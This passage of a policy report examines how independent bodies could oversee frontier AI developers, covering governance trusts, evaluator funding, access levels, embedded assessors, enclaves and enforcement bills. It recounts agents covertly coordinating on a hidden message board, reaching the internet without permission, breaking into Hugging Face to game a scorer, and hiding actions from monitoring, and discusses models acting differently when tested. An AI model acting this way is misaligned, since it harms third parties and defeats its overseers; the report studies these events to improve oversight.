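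Vacancies can matter even more. Jay Kreps, one of the directors elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if the board had split between the two groups, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote, although the trust was supposed to have a majority. An agreement can prevent this by naming a substitute for every member in advance, or by suspending the tie-break while a seat is empty. The trust also had two of its own five trustee seats open until the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs filled one in October.

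The trust's main power is over directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board but otherwise has no vote on matters put to stockholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, but on undisclosed terms. loops found a more limited right in the charter, which requires Anthropic to notify the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust can try to stop them through its directors.

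If the developer in the running example had a trust like this one, the trustees could not forbid the release directly. They would have to persuade their four directors to vote against it, or replace any who refused, and the board would then have to instruct management, all before the release date. The directors might well resist. Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic has also signed contracts and leases that will cost it about $895 billion, almost entirely for computing power and the facilities to house it, and it must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. A director who votes for a long delay has to consider how the company will pay those bills.

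The founders also limit the trust's power, because they hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes how this could change. If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special voting shares of both founders and employees disappear. The trust would then be much stronger, although thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

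The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board. This exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. loops infers that the trust chose Liddell too.

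### OpenAI's committee and the Microsoft panel

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can veto releases directly, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for a set of commitments. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, the committee may require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

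The committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The other three members were directors of both organisations, so most of the committee helped run the company whose releases it might have to block. To address this conflict, the undertakings require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a director can nearly always give a safety reason for a profitable decision.

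By the standards of the running example, the committee is closer to a strong internal check than to a neutral third party. A government partner has no say in who sits on it, and Sam Altman was one of the Foundation directors who chose its members. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether it uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

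The expert panel in the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 had a much smaller job. If OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, the panel would check the claim. If the panel confirmed it, OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft could also lose some of its rights to OpenAI's research early. The panel couldn't start a review itself, and it had no say over whether OpenAI trained or released anything. The companies didn't say in their announcement who would choose or pay the experts, even though billions of dollars could depend on the panel's finding.

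The panel's role has since shrunk. Under revised terms that the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so a finding by the panel would no longer end them. The panel is still a useful model for a narrow dispute in which two companies disagree about a fact but have agreed in advance on what follows from it. A dispute over a dangerous release also involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, and technical experts have no special authority to decide that for everybody else.

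### Paying the evaluators

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic looks like that kind of business.

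The fee and the partnership create separate conflicts of interest. If Faculty writes a damaging report, Anthropic can decline to renew the evaluation contract, and Accenture may also lose sales unrelated to evaluation. Barring other business with Anthropic would remove the second risk but not the first.

Accenture has many clients, so losing one would hurt it less than it would hurt a small nonprofit, but size doesn't guarantee independence. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Together these fees were well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, yet Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's true condition. We can't tell from this case how often payment corrupts auditors, because clients pay nearly all company auditors and most audits don't end in scandal. We also can't tell whether Andersen would have caught the problems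 if somebody else had paid the bill. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case cautiously, to illustrate the tension between scrutiny and financial dependence.

Nguyen and colleagues consider the credit-rating industry the closest parallel, because bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. That model damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. The parallel is a good one because an agency that wants repeat business has a reason to please the issuer with every rating, even if nobody asks it to lie.

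Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Such pilots would remove the fee but leave the company in control of access. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. An evaluator that expects to need access again may soften its criticism even if the company has never paid it. They therefore propose that developers commit both money and access for several years, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either after a bad report.

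The nonprofit's donors also matter. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund that will give money to philanthropic organisations. An evaluator that accepted a grant from that fund would again depend on Anthropic, and possibly on its share price.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating laboratories pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body. If five developers contribute equally, one that stops paying in protest cuts the budget by 20%, whereas a developer that pays its evaluator directly can cut off the whole budget. Bank supervisors have similar protection because their funding comes from the state or a levy.

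Paying a third party from a pool of developers' contributions doesn't help much if all the contributors want the same thing. Five developers that all want faster approvals can press for them together and cut the budget if the administrator refuses. Contributions should therefore be compulsory and fixed for several years, and the contributors should not appoint a majority of the body that spends them. Someone still has to appoint that body, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that no design can finally settle who oversees the overseers.

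Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the funding by task. Only non-industry money would fund the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, which every evaluator would use. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the evaluations. This split keeps industry money out of the standards, where a conflict of interest does the most damage, since a company that influences the standard doesn't need to influence the test. The main weakness is that governments and foundations would have to pay for the standards indefinitely, and that funding would be easy to cut when budgets are tight.

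Nguyen and colleagues were responding to Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the US brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. The financial body guards against industry control by requiring public governors to outnumber industry ones. That may not be enough, because a public governor can acquire industry interests later. Nguyen and colleagues also want conflict-of-interest rules that would make evaluation a career in itself, so that fewer evaluators treat the work as a route into the companies they assess.

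### Overseers that developers choose

Some proposals let the developer pick its overseer from a list of private bodies that the government has approved. The UN's scientific panel on AI lists one version, called regulatory markets, among its options. Regulated companies would have to buy oversight from private supervisors, which governments would license and supervise. In other versions, the private bodies are called independent verification organisations.

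*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body certifies that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer gets protection from tort lawsuits when users misuse its models. Ball argues that a traditional regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several competing bodies could try different standards and ways of checking compliance. The certifying body would look at the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, so its remit would cover prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

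Developers may shop for a lenient overseer, and competition among overseers can do harm even if all of them are honest. Suppose each overseer wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time, as assumed earlier, and their errors are independent. A developer that can go to five overseers in turn and keep the first approval would then get a dangerous model approved 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% if it had to accept a single overseer's verdict. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Correlated errors would lower the 41% figure, but real differences in strictness would raise it, since a developer can learn which overseer to try first.

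Several rules would help prevent developers from shopping for a lenient overseer. The licensing agency could assign overseers by lot, or let a developer choose one but hold it to that choice for several years. It could also keep a register of every application, so that a second overseer would know if the first had refused. And it could retest a random sample of approved models and publish the results, which would expose an overseer that approved too many bad models. Assignment by lot is the strongest protection against shopping, but it removes much of the competition that Ball wants.

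Under Ball's proposal, government authorises and oversees the private bodies, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. The natural penalty for a lenient body is to lose its authorisation. This penalty would work better if the developers that the body had certified also lost their protection from lawsuits, because they would then have a reason to avoid lenient bodies. But government might be unwilling to revoke the authorisation of a body that certifies most of the leading developers, since doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

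A developer can also leave a voluntary scheme whenever oversight costs it more than the legal protection is worth. If an overseer demands a six-month delay, the developer will compare the lost sales with the lawsuits it expects to face without the protection, and for a very profitable model the sales may be worth more. Because the protection covers misuse by users, it gives a developer less reason to accept a delay when the danger is that the model itself will behave badly.

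The Boeing 737 MAX is a standard warning about handing oversight to private parties. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking on its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Because Boeing employees did that checking, the case is stronger evidence against letting a developer's own staff certify its models than against using licensed outsiders. However, Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and a fully independent inspector who relied on what they said could have been misled too.

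## Letting the third party see enough to decide

An independent overseer can still reach the wrong decision if it knows only what the developer chooses to tell it. The agreement that creates the overseer should therefore list what the developer must show it, and the list will differ for a training run, a release and a withdrawal.

### What each decision requires

Before a training run starts, the overseer needs to know how much compute the developer will use, what data the model will learn from, and how the developer will isolate and monitor the model. It also needs to see the training environments (the simulated tasks in which the model practises and earns rewards), because a badly designed one can reward cheating.

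*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, sets out what an assessor could examine during training. The assessor could test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, inspect the training data, and read a log of what the developer noticed during the run and what it changed in response. For example, a developer that finds alarming reasoning in a half-trained model might train it on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. If this happens often enough, the model may learn to sound harmless without becoming harmless. The assessor could use the log to see how many times the developer had intervened, which the finished model would not reveal.

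To decide on a release, the third party needs results from tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and records of incidents during internal use. In the running example, the neutral body needs the full transcripts of the power-grid test and figures on how often the developer's filters catch requests of that kind.

The best evidence for deciding whether to withdraw approval comes from the model's use, such as reports of misuse and the developer's own monitoring. New tests may also be necessary. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, suggests testing again when a developer connects a model to new tools or lets customers train it further, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. Any of these can make a model more dangerous after an overseer has approved it.

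### What an assessor can conclude at each level of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels.

| Level | What the assessor gets | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, including the model's written reasoning; checkpoints; a version trained without refusals; basic facts about data and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses. A clean result gives only basic assurance. |
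| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus the probabilities behind the model's answers, the option to train it further on the assessor's own data, the responses of its safety filters, and details of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of where its safeguards fail |
| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the model's internal activity, a detailed breakdown of its training data, and the developer's full test reports; more than 20 business days | The most accurate assessment, including signs of hidden abilities and a check on the developer's own results |

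Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An assessor who can also see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 access for minor updates and AL2 for releases with a large jump in capability. They suggest AL3 for several cases, including models with such a jump whose deployment depends on the evaluation. A dispute over a new frontier model usually fits that description, so the neutral body settling it should ask for AL3, even though outside evaluators have usually had much less access.

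The case for AL3 rests mainly on research with models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also found that evaluators often had far less than 20 business days; Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thirty days in the running example contain 20 to 22 business days, so if the neutral body ran a full AL3 assessment itself, it would have almost no time left to deliberate.

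METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It received the finished model, a version that OpenAI called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. This access is close to AL1. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post about the results.

Black-box evidence gets weaker as models learn to recognise tests, because a model capable of deception could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need white-box access. Even white-box access would not make tests fully predictive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative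 beyond the settings tested.

### Why testing the finished model is too late

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash-testing cars. Testing before sale makes sense for cars because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a frontier model can cause harm while it is still inside the company.

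Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model might sabotage its successor, or keep running without permission, long before anyone considers releasing it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Tests of the finished model reveal little about its earlier behaviour or these procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research concludes that testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face.

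The dates support that conclusion. They come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 17 July contact, which Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an AI agent left a note for other agents, the first entry on an improvised message board. |
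| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, but its leaders didn't know about the board or what it meant. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board after OpenAI had repaired the system and resumed its tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
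| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. |
| 19–21 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. |

OpenAI took 69 days from the first note to work out what its agents had done. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, more than six weeks after that note. GPT-5.6 Sol later played a smaller part in the attack than the internal prototype did, and even a perfect evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered the prototype.

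An embedded evaluator reading the same records might also have missed the problem. OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not connect them to it. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The incident is strong evidence that access to a finished model is not enough, but only moderate evidence that embedding an evaluator would be enough. The evaluator would also need to see incident records from every team, and someone at the company would have to be obliged to act on a warning.

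*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns. The escalation procedure matters more than the reports in a case like this one. Less than a quarter passed between the first note and OpenAI's public statement, so a quarterly report could have come out after the damage was done.

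### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the late-May sighting, so the investigators could say little about why OpenAI had missed the early signs.

Their work still changed the public understanding of the attack. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, which told them things nobody could have learned from the attack alone. Early accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers to a test. But according to the investigators, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

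Reuters reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A neutral body therefore needs enough staff to read what it receives, and it should draw its own random samples, because a large set of files chosen by the developer could still leave out the ones that matter.

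### From a pledge to contracts

In his pledge on 12 September, Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman's matching promise included employee-like access. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of evaluation groups signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what kind of access they had. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagreed with each other or with the company's staff.

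The White House accord of 29 September, which executives of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker NVIDIA also signed, did not specify how outside reviews should work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The disagreements became public in October. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information, according to CNBC (2026). Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The public evidence does not settle who was right, but evaluators depend on staff being willing to talk to them, so a contract should state which conversations are allowed and protect employees who take part.

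Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in some of its talks.

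Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but with new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could hold back the reports its pledge was meant to produce. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

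OpenAI had already run a stricter pilot. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

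An evaluator that can only inspect and warn has little influence if it can't publish its findings. A neutral body with a veto can act on evidence it keeps secret, so it could accept tighter limits on publication in return for fuller access. It should still publish its decision, the grounds for it in general terms, and a list of what the developer refused to show, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had decided well.

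### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to the terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

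Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than to an overseer's.

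Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. That last right is valuable because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, though if it does, readers still won't learn what the employee said.

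Critics quickly pointed out that the agreements did not provide the access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams and can choose which staff they interview. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, which OpenAI had signed voluntarily, and thought the four assessors were good choices, but he agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

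OpenAI responds that this is only a first phase and that it plans further embedded work. It says the current access lets assessors uncover failures it had not anticipated. It also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which is less demanding than what Altman asked for in September.

The critics are right about the gap between the pledge and the contracts. When OpenAI selects the interviewees, an assessor may never meet the person who saw something in late May, whereas a suspicious employee can usually ask a colleague in another team. Still, checkpoints and training records are far more than METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. For a neutral body with power over a release, the most important improvement would be the right to choose its own interviewees and files, and to appeal to someone outside the company if the developer refuses.

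### Inspecting without taking anything away

A developer can give an overseer most of this information without handing over its data, weights or compute. The simplest way is supervised inspection on the developer's premises. In the pilot at OpenAI, the two researchers worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them on site. The researchers still found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

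Supervision protects some secrets better than others. Apollo Research's proposal for training-run assessments distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as a clever training method. A developer can stop an inspector from copying a huge dataset by limiting how much data leaves its computers. That limit doesn't protect a method the inspector can remember, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement and perhaps a ban on working for a rival soon afterwards.

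An assessor can also avoid seeing the raw training data by writing instructions for an AI model to scan it for signs of deception, then having the developer run the scan and report the scores. This protects the data well, but the assessor has to trust that the developer ran the scan honestly and on the complete dataset. Apollo Research also thinks assessors will almost certainly need to see some raw examples to write good instructions.

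### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that reduces the need for trust by running an agreed program on data that no party can read. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, by the privacy technology nonprofit OpenMined, explains how it works. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and in theory nobody can extract the key without breaking the chip. Others can encrypt data so that only this chip can decrypt it. The chip also encrypts its working memory, so even the computer's owner cannot see what it is processing. To show which program it is running, the chip produces a fingerprint of it, which everyone can check against the program they agreed on. This is called attestation.

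In the running example, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the partner wants to keep its power-grid test secret because the questions reveal weaknesses in the grid. Each encrypts its secret and sends it to the enclave, which runs the test and releases only the score. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, stress that evaluators need this protection as much as developers do, since a test loses much of its value if the developer sees it in advance and can train its model to pass.

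Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the developer supplied the right model. A developer could load a tamer version than the one it plans to release. To prevent this, the enclave could also publish a fingerprint of the weights, which the neutral body could compare with one taken on the servers that customers use. Those servers would then need trustworthy hardware as well.

The technology may also be too immature for the largest models. OpenMined says that enclaves now perform about as well as ordinary chips, but the complete systems it describes did not exist when it wrote. Charnock and colleagues think that such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate, and they note that an enclave still requires all parties to be online at the same time. The same hardware can also lock a model so that nobody can run it without permission,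 but that is a form of custody.

### Proofs that reveal only the claim

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, which commits the developer to one model without revealing them. It then runs an agreed test and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Unlike an enclave, this method doesn't depend on a chip keeping its key secret, but producing the proof takes much more computation than running the test. For a frontier model, the method is therefore better suited to a few narrow claims than to a full evaluation.

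A proof also establishes only the exact statement the parties wrote down. It can confirm that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but not that those were the right requests to test, or that the developer will release the same model next month.

### Runs that nobody has declared

Enclaves and proofs provide evidence only about the computations that somebody submits to them, so they cannot show that a developer has no undeclared training runs. If an on-site inspector can read complete records of how work was assigned to chips, she may find an undeclared run in that data centre, but she learns nothing about data centres she doesn't know exist.

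To rule out undeclared runs, an overseer would need an independent count of the developer's chips and some way to check what the chips are doing. Employees who can safely report a hidden run would also help. In the running example, this gap may not matter much, because the developer has already declared the model in dispute. It matters far more when rivals agree to slow down together, since a secret training run is the most obvious way to cheat.

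## Making a decision binding without holding the system

On the thirtieth day, the neutral body in the running example forbids the release, and the developer announces that it will go ahead the next morning. The developer still has the weights and the chips, so the body needs someone who can compel the developer to obey, or at least impose a penalty that outweighs the benefit of the release.

### Who acts when the developer refuses

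The times in this table are rough, and reflect ordinary commercial and administrative practice.

| Source of force | Who acts if the developer refuses | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The overseer, by asking a court or an arbitrator to enforce it | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one |
| Licence | The licensing agency, by withholding or withdrawing permission | At once if release needs permission first; weeks or more to withdraw a licence |
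| Court order | The judge, who can punish the company for contempt | Hours or days in an emergency |
| Fines | A regulator or a court, usually after a hearing | Months or years, though daily fines can build up in the meantime |
| Customers | Each customer, by suspending or ending its contract | At once if the contract allows it, otherwise at renewal |
| Insurers | The insurer, by refusing cover | Usually at the yearly renewal |
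| Cloud providers | The provider, by suspending service | Hours, if the contract allows it |

A contract gives the body little more than the right to go to court. In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, even before hearing from the developer, though an order issued that way normally lasts no more than 14 days. The body has to be a party to the contract, and the contract should say that the body may seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Otherwise, a body that loses no money when the developer breaks its promise might win only token damages.

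A judge can make a company switch off a hosted model a week after its release, but can't recall published weights. The contract should therefore require the developer to give notice before publishing weights. Ten working days' notice would leave time for an emergency hearing.

A licensing requirement changes who has to sue. An objector would otherwise have to persuade a judge to stop a release, but when the law forbids release without a licence, the developer has to persuade the agency, and go to court if it refuses. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes aviation as its model, where regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. The legislation Anthropic proposed alongside the essay is weaker than aviation certification, because a developer could release a model unless an agency acted to stop it.

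Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make outside supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power. Some of these companies could act faster than a court, but they have their own interests. A hospital that relies on a model may not want to lose it. An insurer that excludes catastrophes from its policies has little reason to prevent them, and Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be uninsurable. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and also own shares in it, so cutting it off would reduce both their rental income and the value of their shares.

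### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues also make the most detailed proposal for a contractual power to halt work. They would put an independent team inside each frontier laboratory, with the same access as an employee and funding from a common pool. Unlike an embedded evaluator, the team could halt any action on a short, published list. They suggest three: starting a training run above a stated amount of compute, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

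Before using the stop, the team would take its concern to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person who holds the stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. The laboratory would write down in advance which tests and incident reviews it must finish before the next big step, and the supervisor would check that it had finished them. Rosenbacke and colleagues list what the contract would still have to settle, including how much evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how the laboratory can appeal quickly. Anyone who overrides a stop would have to publish their name and reason.

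The list of actions is the most important part of such a contract, because a laboratory can agree to a stop and then set the thresholds so high that it never applies. A list written in good faith can still have gaps. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face to justify their third item, but nobody at OpenAI had decided to let those agents out. The power to block tests from resuming after a breach would have been more useful, because OpenAI restarted its tests days before the attack. A supervisor who understood the earlier breach could have used that power in time.

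The outside body at the top of the ladder is the weakest part of the design. Only that body could extend an emergency stop, but the paper describes it as five to seven people who read laboratories' public answers about who holds control, publish judgements every six months and never evaluate a model. Such a group isn't equipped to decide within days whether a dangerous capability is real. Either the body needs technical staff on call, or an arbitrator or a court should decide whether to extend stops.

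Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract has limits, since a laboratory facing a stop on years of work can withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't reach. The contract could make this harder by requiring a year's notice for withdrawal, which would outlast most disputes, and by binding affiliates and successors. An arbitration clause would make it harder to escape the contract by moving abroad, because courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention. However, those courts have more experience with awards of money than with orders to halt a training run. None of these terms would hold a company determined to leave, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight needs a statute.

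A stop that binds only the first laboratory to sign puts that laboratory at a disadvantage, because its rivals can carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, as many treaties do. Until then, a laboratory could publish its own limits and explain any breach.

### Six American designs

A statute binds even companies that would never sign an agreement. American proposals from 2026 differ mainly in who can order a stop and whether it stays in force while the parties dispute it.

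Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) offers legislators several ways to give a government agency the power to block frontier AI. The company's October letter to California governor Gavin Newsom asks for court orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines an emergency order with a court's approval. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint gives nobody that power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint clause by clause. Two House bills would give the power to block to a cabinet secretary: the FRONTIER Act, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

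| Design | Who can order a stop | When it binds | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework (court option) | A court, at the agency's request | When the court rules, or earlier if the law allows provisional measures | A provisional stop ends after a set period |
| Anthropic, October letter | A court, at the state attorney general's request | When the court rules | The model proceeds |
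| ARI | Senior federal officials, then a court | At once | The order lapses after 72 hours unless officials have gone to court, and later if the court doesn't rule |
| OpenAI blueprint | Nobody | Never | The developer may release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | When the Secretary issues the order | A provisional order expires after 45 days, a final one after 90 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | When the Secretary issues the order | The order stands; silence on an appeal counts as a refusal |

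In most of these designs, a government holds the power to block, and in the running example the government is also the objecting party. A neutral third party serves only as the evaluator, whose findings may be needed before the government can block, or as the judge.

### When the evaluator's finding comes first

Anthropic's framework would let an agency act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
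2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

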